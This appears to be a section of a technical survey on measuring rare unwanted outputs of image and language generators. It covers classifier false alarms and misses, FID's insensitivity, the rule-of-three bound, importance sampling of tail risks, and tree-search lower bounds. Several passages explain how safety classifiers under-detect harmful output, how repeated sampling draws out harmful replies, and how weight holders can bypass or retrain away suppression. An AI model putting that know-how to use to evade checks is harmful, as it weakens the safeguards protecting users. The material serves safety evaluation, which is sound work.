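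When unwanted outputs are rare, a classifier's false alarms can outnumber its correct detections. If one output in 1,000 is unwanted and a classifier flags 90% of unwanted outputs and 1% of the others, the measured rate is 1.1%, about eleven times the true rate. With the same classifier, the measured rate is too low once the true rate exceeds about 9%. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) describes the same shift from overestimates to underestimates for content on online platforms.

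A classifier that misses most unwanted output is more dangerous because its reports look reassuring. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a language model that checked the work of automated transaction agents. The model detected only about a fifth of the known kinds of defect. The paper concludes that a reported rate of 0% from such a checker places no limit on the true rate unless people also label some of the cases.

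### Why FID moves for other reasons

FID, which measures the distance between the distributions of generated and real images, is a poor check on avoidance because it barely responds to small amounts of unwanted data. Suppose a share $\varepsilon$ of the output is unwanted and the rest is perfect. The average of the generated images' FID features then lies a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the way from the wanted average to the unwanted one, and the first term of FID is the square of that shift. Reducing $\varepsilon$ from 9.1% to 2% lowers this term from 0.8% to 0.04% of the squared distance between the wanted and unwanted averages. A slight blur affects every image and can easily outweigh this gain.

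Training on unwanted images can improve FID. Takahashi and colleagues point out that these images are additional training data, and that a model can learn about edges and textures from images of any class. They also observed that the images their method substituted for unwanted ones were of slightly lower quality. PuriGAN's results on uncontaminated data suggest that marked examples can have a similar benefit.

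FID does respond strongly when the unwanted share is large. Only 31.8% of the pretrained CIFAR-10 model's outputs were vehicles, and its FID against real vehicles was 84.1. Fine-tuning on the contaminated vehicle collection, without any avoidance method, raised the share to 74.1% and lowered FID to 26.7. Comparing an avoidance method with the pretrained model would therefore overstate the method's benefit, because most of the improvement comes from training on vehicles.

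The number of images also matters, because fewer images give noisier averages and covariances, and this noise increases the distance. Takahashi and colleagues generated as many images as each test set contained: 3,200 for STL10 vehicles and 4,800 for STL10 animals. Their results allow fair comparisons between methods only within the same row.

### When no unwanted output appears

Suppose a careful evaluator looks at $n$ independent outputs and finds nothing unwanted. If the true rate is $p$, this happens with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting that to 5% and solving for $p$ gives the 95% upper bound:

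$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If none of n trials produces an unwanted output, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about 3/n. This is the rule of three, which Hanley and Lippman-Hand discussed in 1983 for medical trials without complications. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) applies it to safety tests of AI models. No harmful output in 520 trials gives an upper bound of 0.57%, and none in 2,100 gives 0.14%. With 5,000 clean images the bound is 0.06%, so a service that generates a million images a day could still produce 600 unwanted ones a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean samples.

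If the classifier catches a share $s$ of unwanted outputs, the bound becomes $3/(sn)$, which is $15/n$ for a classifier that catches a fifth of them. There is no bound for a kind of unwanted output that the classifier never detects.

The samples must also be independent. In Kaur's example, an expert sends a model 100 prompts, each based on the previous reply. These count as one trial, because a different expert might have gone in another direction from the start. Images in a PU Steering batch aren't independent either, because they share ancestors and a classifier, and in one setting the unwanted rate varied greatly between batches. Counting batches instead of images is safer. If 40 independent batches contain nothing unwanted, we can be 95% confident that at most about 7% of batches contain any.

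The bound applies only to the conditions of the test. An evaluator can sample from a digit generator that takes no prompts exactly as a user would. With a text-to-image model, however, the result depends on the prompts, and Kaur points out that a clean result on one set of prompts does not bound the rate for another.

### Sharper estimates of rare outputs

Evaluators can estimate the probability of a rare output from a language model without waiting for ordinary sampling to produce it. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) use importance sampling. They alter a model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, sample from the altered model, and weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. With 500 samples, they can estimate probabilities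 of around one in 10,000. The method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, but it can underestimate the risk if the altered model rarely produces some kind of harmful reply that the original can produce.

They also tested repeated sampling by giving an 8-billion-parameter model 313 harmful requests, without any tricks to get around its safety training. When the model always chose the most probable next token, it gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of the requests. When it generated 10,000 random replies to each request, 74.0% of the requests produced at least one reply that the classifier judged harmful. This result is very sensitive to classifier errors, since an average of one false alarm per 10,000 replies would by itself affect 63% of requests. They also found that harmless-looking changes in wording could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

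Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026), in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, calculate a bound that is certain to hold rather than 95% likely to. A language model's possible replies form a tree, with a known probability on every branch. The true probability of a harmful reply is at least the total probability of the harmful replies found in the tree. The search can therefore use any shortcut, because a poor one only makes the bound weaker.

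In one test, ordinary sampling with a budget of 1,000 tokens found nothing harmful, which left a range of 0 to about 5% for the probability of a harmful reply. With the same budget, the tree search proved that the probability was at least four in ten million. The tree search improves only the lower bound, so it can show that a model can produce a harmful reply, but not that such replies are rare. It also covers only one prompt at a time, and in this test a list of keywords determined what counted as harmful.

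### "Rarely produces" and "cannot produce"

Bergamin and colleagues hoped for generators that avoid unwanted data by "removing the capability to generate it altogether", but their experiments measured how often V-ABC produces an unwanted digit when sampled normally. Kaur explains that no number of clean samples can show that the capability is gone, because a model that can produce something but almost never does will pass the test nearly as often as a model that can't. One reproducible failure would be enough to show that the model still has the capability.

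Strictly speaking, a generator can almost always produce unwanted output. An ordinary language model gives every text some probability, and V-ABC's decoder does the same for every image if we treat it as the Gaussian distribution in its definition. It is more useful to ask how much effort it takes to get the unwanted output, whether through more samples, an unusual prompt or further training.

Anyone who has the weights can bypass rejection or negative guidance with almost no effort. Retraining changes the weights, but the model may still produce unwanted images that it no longer connects with the forbidden word, and further training on a harmless subject can weaken the suppression. Filtering the training data removes more of the capability, though Friedrich and colleagues found that it does not remove all of it.

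Shilov and colleagues' retraining test measures how deeply a subject has been removed from a language model by counting how much text the model needs to relearn it. A similar test on digits would take little compute for V-ABC or PU diffusion. One could train the model further on a few 8s and compare how quickly it starts producing 8s again with how quickly a model that has never seen an 8 learns to draw one.
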